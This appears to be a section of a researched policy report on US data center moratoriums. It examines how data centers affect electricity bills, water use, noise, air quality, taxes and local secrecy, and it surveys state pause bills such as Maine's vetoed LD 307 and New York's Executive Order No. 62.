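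The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers. This is a projection, and developers may never build many of the announced projects. But it suggests that residents who worry mainly about new substations are focusing on the smaller cost.

The older studies are good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills, but they are a poor basis for predicting how a new one will affect bills on a grid that has run short of spare capacity.

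### DTE's pipeline and the Saline contract

A single data center campus will add 25% to the load of DTE, Detroit's electric utility, company officials told Utility Dive. The campus, in Saline Township, went ahead after the township settled a zoning lawsuit. It will need 1,400 MW, which implies that DTE's existing load is about 5,600 MW. DTE was also in late-stage talks over another 3,000 MW of data centers, and 3,000 to 4,000 MW more was at an earlier stage. If all of these opened, DTE's load would more than double.

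The second group alone could require up to 4,000 MW of new generation and storage, according to New Project Media's *DTE Energy in advanced talks for second hyperscale project* (2026). DTE executives said on an earnings call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that the company has since signed a contract to supply a 1,000 MW data center for Google and submitted the contract to state regulators for approval.

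In its application for the Saline contracts, DTE Electric expected the campus to start drawing power in January 2027 and reach full load by that December. This schedule adds to the strain on the grid because few utilities could build a large power plant that quickly. DTE plans to invest nearly $2 billion in batteries, which can cover peaks in demand but do not generate electricity.

The customer, an Oracle subsidiary called Green Chile Ventures, signed a 19-year contract for power and a 15-year contract for storage. State regulators approved both on December 18, 2025, on condition that DTE bear any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). In the illustration above, this condition would shift the $90 increase from households to the utility's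 shareholders if the customer left early.

Dan Scripps, the commission's chair, said the contracts "show a net financial benefit to DTE's other customers", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). That is plausible if Oracle stays for the full term and pays more than it costs to serve. The protection will be harder to apply if DTE builds a plant or line that serves both the campus and other customers, because regulators will have to decide who should pay for it. DTE earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to build more and to describe new projects as benefiting all customers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize a report that criticizes utilities in general for this and also objects to special contracts because their terms are often confidential.

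### Ohio's minimum bills

A state can set standard rates and conditions for all very large customers, called a large-load tariff, instead of negotiating each contract separately. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new tariffs of this kind between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from the last two years.

Ohio's best-known tariff began when the local utility, AEP Ohio, could not keep up with demand from data centers. Central Ohio's peak demand was about 4,000 MW in 2023. AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect another 4,000 MW of data centers by 2030, and developers had proposed 30,000 MW beyond that, News From The States reported. The utility stopped signing new data center agreements in the region, in effect imposing its own moratorium, and asked the state for new terms.

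On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, as PUCO (2025) announced. It applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW:

- The largest customers pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contract, even if they use less. The old minimum was 65%. A data center with a 300 MW contract would pay for 255 MW in a month when it drew only 150.
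- The contract runs for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. During the ramp-up, payments are based on 50% of the contracted load in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90%, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.
- A customer without strong credit ratings and ample cash must put up collateral.
- After eight years a customer can leave by giving three years' notice or paying a fee. The law firm Vorys puts the fee at three years of minimum charges.

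Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. According to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's own account, they proposed an alternative that would have shifted more costs onto households. In an order quoted by EPRI, the commission accepted that data centers could be treated differently from factories because they carry "a different type of risk".

AEP Ohio's data center tariff makes it expensive to reserve power for a project that may never open, and it protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it promised. But it secures payment only for the infrastructure that delivers electricity. Households still buy power at PJM's prices, which rise with demand even if data centers pay their own bills. The tariff does not apply in Urbana, which AES Ohio serves. Most tariffs of this kind are too new for anyone to know how they will perform when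 a large customer leaves.

### Pledges to pay, and a separate auction

On March 4, 2026, the day after Urbana's vote, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. The trade group NetChoice argues that the economic evidence supports this "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", citing the EPRI paper. That paper's data end in 2024, before the price increases that led to the pledge.

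Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, said companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). A developer can pay for a substation, as Thor promised to do for grid upgrades in Urbana, but it cannot pay for the increase its demand causes in everyone else's capacity price because no one bills it for that increase.

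Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. Those that can't would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay a price based on their own demand and would not pay for data centers that never open.

In July 2026, PJM's board proposed an extra "backstop" auction to fill the capacity shortfall, along with plans for curtailment, which means cutting a data center's power when the grid is short of power (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). PJM then asked federal regulators to approve the auction, but acknowledged that the plan would work only if states took steps to protect their retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

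The regular auction still includes data centers. In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast. Otherwise, they said, customers could pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### What a local moratorium can do about bills

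Like Baltimore, a single town can do little about electricity prices shared across a region, and a developer it turns away may build elsewhere on the same grid and add the same demand.

Even if Thor never built anywhere, each home would save only about $1 to $2.50 a year. That is a proportional share of the $105 a year, given that Thor's first building in Urbana might draw 90 to 180 MW and the auctions that set 2026 prices included roughly 8,000 to 12,000 MW of data center load. Urbana's residents would save no more than households in New Jersey, and would give up the project's tax revenue.

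Many moratoriums together could affect prices more than a single one, because capacity prices depend on forecasts of electricity demand. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that growing opposition made the pace of construction harder to predict, Utility Dive reported. If enough towns refuse data centers, the demand forecast should fall, and so should prices. But PJM would have to remove the canceled projects from its forecast before an auction, since customers cannot get their money back afterward.

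A moratorium affects the local network more directly, and it can give state regulators time to adopt a tariff before a large customer signs a contract. This matters most in a place like Boone, whose small utility would have few other customers to share the cost if a data center closed early.

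## Water, noise, tax revenue and secrecy: what the evidence shows

Besides electric bills, residents in most of these disputes complained about water, noise and secrecy, while developers pointed to the jobs and taxes their projects would bring. The evidence is most detailed on water. The strain a data center puts on the local water supply depends mainly on how it releases heat outdoors.

### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

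*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common cooling system with three loops. The first carries heat away from the servers in air or liquid. The second, usually chilled water, takes that heat to a chiller, and the third releases it outside the building.

In an evaporative system, warm water falls through an outdoor cooling tower while fans draw air up past it. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The operator has to replace that water and, because minerals build up in what is left, drain the tower regularly. The University of Michigan guide warns that this wastewater can contain biocides and other chemicals that some local treatment plants aren't equipped to handle.

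If the outdoor loop is closed and gives off its heat through a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, the system needs very little water after the first filling. For a data center with 100 MW of computing equipment, Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, which is what three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

A developer can truthfully promise closed-loop cooling even if only the indoor loops are closed and an outdoor tower still evaporates water. Meta's campus in Indiana has closed-loop liquid cooling but will require 8 million gallons a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). Thor's promise of closed-loop cooling in Urbana, where residents feared for Cedar Bog, was therefore less informative about water use than the plans for Monterey Park, which specified air-cooled chillers.

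### How much water a 100 MW data center uses

Suppose a data center's servers draw 100 MW all year, which comes to 876 million kilowatt-hours. If cooling takes 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, the site uses about 1.6 billion liters a year, or 1.1 million gallons a day.

Recent figures from operators are lower. Amazon reported an average of 0.12 liters for 2025 and compared it with an industry average of 0.84, according to WaterTechOnline's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*. TechRadar put Google's average at 1.15. In a two-year trial at a federal laboratory, a hybrid system that could also cool without evaporation cut one data center's water use from 1.27 liters to 0.70.

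*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models a closed-loop system with an air-cooled chiller at a hypothetical site near Detroit. Its results work out to about 0.12 liters, at the high end of the range for such systems.

| Cooling system or operator | Liters per kWh | Liters a year at 100 MW | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 1.8 | 1.6 billion | 1.1 million |
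| Google average | 1.15 | 1.0 billion | 730,000 |
| Industry average cited by Amazon | 0.84 | 740 million | 530,000 |
| Hybrid system in the trial | 0.70 | 610 million | 440,000 |
| Amazon average | 0.12 | 105 million | 76,000 |
| Air-cooled chiller, high estimate | 0.12 | 105 million | 76,000 |

The company averages are not fully comparable because some operators report all the water they take in and others report only the part that evaporates. Seven of the 20 largest operators publish no figure, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper that Amazon funded and that ranks Amazon's water use lowest. Forecasts vary even more. Masanet found published estimates of the US average for 2030 ranging from 0.22 to 2.5 liters, so opponents and developers can both cite a published number. The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions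 about how quickly operators will give up evaporative cooling.

Raeden promised to use at most 600 gallons of water a day at its 100 MW site in Gibraltar, less than 1% of the estimate for an air-cooled chiller. Dry cooling could achieve that, but a town could be sure of the limit only by writing it into a permit or contract.

### The hottest day of the year

Annual averages can hide a small water system's main problem, which is supplying everyone on the day of highest demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that data centers' highest daily water use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times. Amazon, for example, cools with outside air about 90% of the time and evaporates water mainly when the weather is too hot for that. At six times the average, a 100 MW site with Amazon's water efficiency would need about 460,000 gallons on its peak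 day.

A data center also returns less of the water it takes, because about 75% evaporates, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public systems.

Data centers' demand for water is modest nationally but concentrated in particular towns. Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for 0.6–1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, if they use water as intensively as in 2024. In Newton County, Georgia, one developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". The same request would strain Detroit's much larger system less.

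### Trading water for electricity

Dry cooling usually takes more electricity than water cooling. In a model by Alston and colleagues, switching a site with 200 MW of servers from water-cooled to air-cooled chillers cut on-site water use by 97% but raised electricity use by 32%, an average of about 110 MW. The researchers modeled the least efficient version of each system, so the difference at a modern hyperscale site should be smaller. Still, a town that insists on dry cooling to protect its wells may add to the regional electricity demand that its residents also complain about.

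The air-cooled site used 44% less water in total, even after the researchers counted the water that power plants would need to generate its electricity. Newer equipment may reduce the trade-off between water and electricity use. Masanet describes AI servers that can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C (113°F). A dry cooler could then work without a chiller until the outside air reached about 40°C (104°F).

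Most US power plants heat water to make steam and then use more water for cooling. They consume an average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. At that rate, the plants supplying the 100 MW site would consume about 1.1 million gallons a day, as much as the site itself would use at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour.

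The University of Michigan guide cites a much higher national estimate for 2023: 211 billion gallons used at power plants and 17 billion at data centers. ITIF attributes most of the difference between such estimates to hydropower, because some researchers count water that evaporates from reservoirs behind dams. Most of that water would evaporate whether or not anyone built a data center, so the lower estimate is a better guide to how a new data center would affect water use.

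The water used to generate a data center's electricity rarely comes from the town that hosts it. A town's moratorium can protect its own water supply, but not a river used by a power plant elsewhere in the state.

### Noise that meets the legal limit

The evidence on noise in these disputes is mostly assurances, as in Tulsa, and forecasts, as in Monterey Park, where the predicted level equaled the legal limit. Little of it comes from measurements at working data centers.

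Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition responds that the industry follows local noise regulations, WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* reported. Even if it does, neighbors may still be dissatisfied, because many local limits use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a steady hum can bother people more than the reading suggests. The hum also continues all night, when the factories and traffic that the limits were meant for are often quieter.

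Distance reduces noise more reliably. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Tulsa's proposal to increase its setback from 250 to 1,500 feet would therefore cut the sound at the nearest home by about 16 decibels, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. The reduction would be smaller close to a building hundreds of feet long, because sound comes from its whole length.

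During its moratorium, Vienna Township in northeast Ohio considered limiting both decibels and megawatts. A decibel limit addresses noise complaints directly, but the township would need someone to measure the noise after a data center opened.

### Diesel generators and on-site power plants

Hyperscale data centers normally have diesel generators for power failures. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can harm the lungs and heart. Developers say the generators rarely run, and the routine testing planned for Monterey Park is consistent with that. Its 14 generators would each run for 15 to 30 minutes of tests a month, or a combined 42 to 84 hours a year. But if 12 of them ran through a day-long power failure, they would add 288 hours, three to seven times the annual testing total.

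The amount of pollution therefore depends largely on how reliable the local grid is. It also depends on the number and size of the engines, which residents often learn late. In slides from August 2026, the City of Hermantown, Minnesota (2026) said only that a proposed data center's backup generators "may" require an air permit and further environmental review. Minnesota Business First Stop (2026) told developers that the state requires a full environmental impact statement for diesel backup systems larger than 80 MW. A 100 MW data center would exceed that threshold if it backed up its whole load with diesel.

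On-site power plants are a bigger concern for air quality than backup generators because they can run around the clock. Han and colleagues note that developers have increasingly built their own plants, typically gas-fired, where the grid can't supply them quickly enough. A gas turbine that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, while a backup generator in Monterey Park would have run for three to six hours of tests. Turbines burn a cleaner fuel than diesel, and their emissions vary with pollution controls, but the difference in running time is large enough that a town should treat an on-site power plant as a separate project.

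### Jobs, taxes and who did the counting

Most of the jobs end when construction does. Thor's figures for Urbana imply at least 12 construction jobs for each permanent job, and the figures for Monterey Park imply about eight.

For a local government, the main benefit is therefore tax revenue, and most of the large estimates come from groups that want data centers built. In Ohio, an analysis commissioned by the Data Center Coalition found that the industry contributed $931 million in state and local taxes in 2023. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put the 2024 figure at more than $1 billion, but WYSU reported that only $260 million of that came directly from data centers. The rest is an estimate of taxes from other activity, such as suppliers' business and workers' spending, and it depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the data centers.

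A statewide total also does not show what one town would receive, or how much tax revenue the government gave up to attract the projects. Ohio exempts data center materials from sales tax. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy nonprofit, warned in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* that tax breaks for some data centers could outweigh what the community gains.

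Tulsa's $204 million property tax exemption for Meta's Project Anthem works out to roughly $2 million for each permanent job the company expects. Supporters can answer that Meta might otherwise have built elsewhere and paid Tulsa nothing.

Hermantown provides some evidence against that argument. Google had sought up to $80 million in property tax breaks but dropped the request in the weeks before the council's final vote in October 2026. It went ahead anyway, so the project did not depend on the tax breaks. The city now expects about $3 million a year in property tax, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). But the public may gain less than $80 million. In return for the tax breaks, Google would have extended utilities to the site and paid tens of millions of dollars to the city and school district. It is unclear how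 much of that remains in the final agreement.

The University of Michigan guide advises officials to ask for a property tax guarantee and to get a developer's commitments in writing, but Urbana had neither from Thor.

### NDAs, code names and front companies

The non-disclosure agreements that officials sign with developers often cover a project's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name, as Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*.

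Developers often combine an NDA with a code name and a front company. When Meta planned a data center in Rosemount, Minnesota, officials called it "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year, and the company worked through a firm named Jimnist LLC. The city approved a rezoning and a development plan without publicly saying the project was a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

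Three counts give an idea of how common NDAs are:

- **Virginia:** 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one. The figure comes from research at the University of Mary Washington, and the AI Now Institute cites it in arguing for a ban on NDAs.
- **Minnesota:** The Star Tribune asked 12 cities with known proposals, and eight had signed.
- **Wisconsin:** Officials had signed NDAs for four of seven major projects, according to a Wisconsin Watch investigation that WPR published. Officials kept information from the public in the other three communities too.

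Together, these counts come to 37 of 50, or about three-quarters. The samples are not random, and the Wisconsin count covers projects, not local governments. But Quartz (2026) reported that a wider NBC News review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states also found NDAs and apparent shell companies in a majority of cases.

Developers say they need privacy while they work out whether a site is suitable, for example whether the utility can supply enough power. A competitor that learned of a promising site could try to buy it first. Diorio said companies want to protect the edge that technological innovation gives them in "a highly competitive marketplace". Early plans may also change or be abandoned, and cities often keep other kinds of development confidential at the same stage.

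Secrecy also helps developers bargain. An NDA or an anonymous shell company can get a developer better deals on land and subsidies, or let it play one location off against another, according to the Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). A farmer or a city that knew Google was the buyer would probably ask for more money.

A developer may pursue a project even if the city refuses to sign an NDA, though some officials believe there would be no project without one. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign an NDA with CloudHQ, but the developer kept negotiating and won preliminary approval for a 1.5-million-square-foot data center. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments, a first among major technology companies, according to Bisnow.

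A town could keep early talks confidential and still inform the public before it votes. In Pima County, Arizona, NDAs expire 90 days before a county body decides on a project, and officials must then disclose all details, the AI Now Institute reported. In Tulsa, a similar rule would have let residents question Meta before the council voted.

### Hermantown and "Project Loon"

Hermantown is a city of about 10,000 people next to Duluth. By September 2024, its leaders were privately discussing a data center code-named "Project Loon". City and county officials signed nondisclosure agreements with Mortenson, the construction firm that represented the unnamed company behind the project.

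In May 2025 the city announced an environmental review of up to 1.8 million square feet of "light industrial development". The city named Harmony Group LLC as the developer and did not mention a data center. It used an Alternative Urban Areawide Review, which studies the likely effects of development across an area instead of one specific project. Once a city approves such a review, a project that matches its assumptions can avoid further environmental study.

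The label may have been accurate. Minnesota defines a light industrial facility as one that has fewer than 500 employees and a main purpose other than manufacturing, according to the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board, and a data center could meet both tests. But the category also includes buildings that use far less electricity and lack rows of diesel generators, so a resident who read the review could not have known to ask about power use or generators. The state's pollution control agency said the review lacked enough detail to evaluate the environmental effects, as the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Northeastern Minnesota mystery project identified as data center* reported.

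When residents asked whether the project was a data center, the city deflected their questions. The Star Tribune then identified it through public records. In October 2025, after hundreds of opponents rallied near City Hall, the council approved a zoning change for the site. The next month, a residents' group and the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued, alleging that the city knew the project was a data center and never studied its particular effects on water, the grid and neighbors.

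Google identified itself as the company behind the Hermantown data center proposal on March 3, 2026, the day of Urbana's moratorium vote. It said it would cool the buildings with air and use water only for domestic needs, such as in kitchens and bathrooms, according to MPR News' *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown* (2026). A year earlier, this would have answered one of the residents' main concerns, but by the time they heard it, many no longer trusted the city or the company.

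The secrecy also delayed Google. *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* (Anderson, 2026), written for the advocacy group, explained that the city decided to redo the review, which it expected to take about seven months, and that the plaintiffs agreed to pause their lawsuit in the meantime. In Pine Island, another Minnesota city with a Google project and a disputed review, a judge halted construction in May. A settlement in October required a new assessment under state supervision, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026).

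Hermantown's council planned its final votes for October 26 but canceled the meeting after two hours of chanting. On October 30 it limited attendance to 85 people, heard four hours of comments, mostly from opponents, and approved the project unanimously. By then Google had dropped its request for tax breaks, agreed to monitor private wells, reduced the plan from four buildings to three, and lowered the maximum height from 50 feet to 33. A separate $210 million agreement covers the cost of decommissioning the site if Google abandons it.

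Google made these concessions after residents knew what they were dealing with, which suggests that the secrecy had weakened the city's bargaining position. Annie Harala, who chairs the county board, had signed an NDA to learn more about the project and promote growth in the region. She later said such agreements pit counties against each other, and that she would probably not sign another.

The project still faces three lawsuits, over the environmental review, the zoning change and the ownership of the land.

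## State and federal proposals for pauses and disclosure

A township can limit noise or protect a well, but it can't change regional electricity prices or stop a developer from moving to the next county. In 2026, legislators in at least 15 states proposed pauses covering all or a large part of their state. Two legislatures, Maine's and New York's, passed one. Maine's governor vetoed the bill. New York's governor imposed a narrower pause by executive order and had not signed the legislature's version by early December.

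### What the state bills would pause

The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in New York, compared the bills in 14 states as of June 8. They differ most in the size of data center they cover:

| State and bill | Smallest data center covered | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 1515 | 1 MW | Until the grid has met all connection requests, or July 2028 |
| South Carolina H 5526 | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopts an oversight framework |
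| Maine LD 307 | 20 MW | Until November 2027 |
| New York A10141/S9144 | 20 MW | One year, as amended |
| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | 25 MW | Three years |
| South Dakota SB 232 | 50 MW | Until June 30, 2027 |
| Minnesota HB 4888/SB 4298 | 100 MW | Until regulators report, and at least until July 2027 |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 | 100 MW | Until November 2029 |
| Vermont S 205 | 100 MW | Until 2030 |
| Wisconsin SB 1061/AB 1099 | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met |
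| Georgia HB 1059 | Any size | Until December 2028 |
| Michigan HB 5594/HB 5595 | Any size | Until April 2027 |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | Any size | One year |
| Maryland HB 120 | Any size | No end date listed |

Virginia's bill would have stopped many ordinary corporate data centers because its threshold was 1 MW, while Vermont's would stop only the kind of campus that set off most local disputes.

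Most of the bills would use the pause for a study. Oklahoma's study, for example, would cover effects on water supply and property values. South Carolina's pause would end only when the legislature adopted new rules, so it could last indefinitely.

Some legislators wanted permanent limits instead of pauses. Missouri's HB 3390 would bar hyperscale data centers from agricultural, residential and conservation land, and from sites within ten miles of certain recreational lands or five miles of state waters, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). A ten-mile buffer around a single point covers about 314 square miles, so buffers around a few recreational areas could exclude these data centers from most of a county.

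The bills in Virginia, Georgia, South Dakota and Wisconsin failed to advance. Michigan's bills would have barred local governments and the state's utility regulator from approving data centers until April 2027. Governor Whitmer and the House speaker both opposed a statewide pause, so the bills had little chance of becoming law and the state's townships had to rely on their own moratoriums.

### Why the counts differ

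Stateside, a government relations firm, also counted 14 states, but its list, unlike the Rockefeller Institute's, includes Kansas, where SB 531 would apply only in counties short of water. Adding Kansas to the institute's table gives 15 states. In *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counted only bills similar to a federal one that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in March, and found ten in six states. Its lower number can't be the result of an early cutoff, because it published later than the other two.

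Counting bills instead of states also raises the total, because legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers under separate numbers. The 14 states in the table have 18 bill numbers. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) cites more than 300 bills, but that figure covers every kind of data center legislation, and pauses are a small part of it.

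### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature passed LD 307 on April 14, 2026, the first statewide data center moratorium to pass any legislature. It would have halted data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027 while a council studied their long-term effects on grid reliability and electricity customers. Casper (2026), in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, calls it an 18-month moratorium, which matches the time from late April 2026 to November 2027.

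Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. She supported a temporary moratorium and said she would have signed one that exempted a data center planned for the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, and supporters expected the project to help the local economy.

Maine's legislators passed a bill without an exemption, and the state ended up with no pause. Tulsa's council had avoided this problem a month earlier by exempting Project Anthem. Canton, North Carolina, took the opposite view from Mills and adopted a moratorium partly to protect its own mill site.

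Mills said she would set up a council like the one in the bill. Maine could therefore still get the study, but developers could apply for permits during it, which a moratorium is meant to prevent. The veto did not affect local powers, and by June the Rockefeller Institute listed Bangor among the cities with a moratorium or ban.

### New York's bill and the governor's order

New York's moratorium took effect on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. It is separate from the moratorium the legislature had passed six weeks earlier.

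The legislature began with a much broader bill, A10141. It would have barred the state and every local government from issuing data center permits "of any kind" until 90 days after state agencies finished new regulations, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The regulations would have had to follow an environmental study with at least 120 days of public comment and nine regional hearings, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*.

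On June 4 both chambers passed a different bill, A11560, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who sponsored the earlier moratorium, wrote in a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026) that A11560 combined language from five bills. The new bill fixed the pause at one year and applied it to permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC).

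Hochul had said that such decisions should be left to municipalities, News From The States reported just after the vote. Her order goes further than that, but not as far as the bill:

| | Executive order, in force | A11560, passed but unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| What stops | Discretionary DEC permits for new and expanded data centers | DEC permits for new data centers |
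| Length | Up to one year | One year |
| Main exemptions | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Existing data centers, permit renewals and modifications, projects already under construction |
| Who studies the effects | Department of Public Service, with DEC | DEC |
| Electricity costs | Agencies consider a fund that developers would pay into | Utilities must create a separate customer class for large data centers |

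The order is stricter in one respect, because it covers expansions. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the order applies to any project whose permit application DEC had not deemed complete by July 14. The pause therefore applies to a developer who filed early but left out documents. Thor's case in Urbana may depend on a similar question about its site plan.

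The two most careful descriptions of how long New York's pause will last differ slightly. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), like most accounts, gives a maximum of one year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) says the pause lasts until the state completes an environmental review, for which the order sets no deadline. If the review is unfinished on July 14, 2027, developers and the state may disagree about whether the pause ends that day.

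### What the order leaves alone

Developers can easily avoid a 50 MW threshold by planning slightly smaller data centers. The data center proposed for Monterey Park would have drawn up to 49.9 MW, so New York's order would not have stopped it, though the bill would have.

The choice between a 20 MW and a 50 MW threshold, however, makes little difference for the projects now proposed in New York. When the bill passed, 28 large data centers were waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute describes five proposals in detail, and even the smallest, in Albany, would draw 180 MW, far above both thresholds. Its developer calls it an "edge" data center for local customers, not a hyperscale one.

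The order stops only discretionary state permits, meaning those that DEC can refuse or attach conditions to, such as certain air, water and wetlands permits. A project of any size that needs none of these can go ahead with local approval alone, but few of the largest sites are likely to avoid needing one. For example, a 635 MW data center proposed near Massena would have 316 diesel generators, so it would very likely need a state air permit.

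Local boards can also keep working during the pause. The Massena Planning Board was reviewing that project in June, and the order does not prevent it from approving the plans. Towns that want to refuse a data center, or to write rules before they consider one, still need their own moratoriums. Lysander, near Syracuse, had adopted a six-month moratorium in May, after more than 350 residents attended a meeting about a proposed 300 MW campus.

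New York had few large data centers when the pause began. An Associated Press report by Izaguirre (2026) was headlined *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*. Stopping construction there costs the industry less than it would in Virginia or Texas, and Thompson Hine tells developers that they have plenty of alternatives in the region. Like Boone, New York acted before most of the building started.

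New York's pause on data center permits could not have waited much longer. Nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests were in the grid queue by May 2026, including more than 8,000 MW that arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Kelles says the queued sites would use almost twice as much electricity as all the state's households. This seems to assume that every site opens and runs at full power all year. If the sites averaged half their limit, as Smith and colleagues found is typical, they would use about as much as the households, still a very large addition.

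### The review and the unsigned bill

On September 17 the state's Public Service Commission issued a draft scope for the environmental review. It covers costs to electricity customers and effects on water, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1. In the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), Kelles, State Senator Liz Krueger and 54 other legislators asked for more time to comment and for hearings across the state, as the bill would have required.

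The commission held a technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that speakers had assumed data centers would run on fossil fuels until 2035 or 2040. In a release, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (readMedia, 2026), the group asked for a second conference on renewable power. The complaint is serious because the review can compare only the options chosen for study. State staff must publish a white paper on connecting very large electricity customers by February 12, 2027, so the main proposals should appear about five months before the pause is due to end.

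The bill would pause permits for one year but give DEC about 18 months to finish the statewide report. Permits could resume about six months before the findings came out, unless the legislature extended the pause.

On November 10, the state's official record still listed the bill as passed but not signed, according to FingerLakes1's *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argued that the November election results had strengthened the case for it. Critics warned that New York could lose investment to other states. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2, when the bill was on its way to the governor.

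WilmerHale suggests that Hochul's choice of an executive order may show doubt about whether the concerns were well founded, or about how best to address them. She may also have wanted to keep control, since a governor can amend or withdraw an executive order but only the legislature can change a statute. Hochul has also announced plans to seek her own legislation on tax incentives and infrastructure costs in the 2027 session, which starts in January.

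### Disclosure and other conditions

NDAs kept residents of Tulsa and Hermantown from learning who was behind a project until after important votes. A11560 would require the developer of a large new data center to publicly disclose the project's expected electricity demand, water use, wastewater and environmental effects. The developer would also have to list any state or local financial incentives it had received or applied for. DEC could not approve a permit without at least one in-person public hearing.

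These rules would have helped in Urbana, where press accounts of Thor's presentation give no figure for power demand. But they would apply late in the process. By the time a developer seeks a state permit, it may already own the land, and the town may have rezoned it. Kelles's summary of the bill lists no limit on NDAs and no duty to name the company that will use the servers. Pima County's rule, under which NDAs expire 90 days before a vote, handles the early stage better.

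The figures would also be forecasts, and an annual figure for water may not show how much a site would use on its peak day. The bill would require independent audits of a developer's promised investments in the community, but Kelles describes no similar check on electricity or water use after a site opens.

For the statewide report, DEC would have to find out how many data centers operate in New York, how much electricity and water they use, where the water comes from and what subsidies they receive. Detroit's planners lacked a reliable list of data centers even for their own city. With public data from working sites, a town could check a developer's promises.

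Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, already requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere. This helps planners avoid counting one project twice, but it does little to inform neighbors about upcoming projects because the disclosure goes to the utility.

New Jersey regulated costs without imposing a pause. In July 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws that set up a separate rate-setting process for data centers, removed a bonus that utilities earned for belonging to the regional grid, and required state approval for more types of transmission projects. Earthjustice cited the laws as an example for Hochul in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), four days before her order. The laws address transmission charges that a local moratorium can't control, though New Jersey still buys capacity at PJM's shared price.

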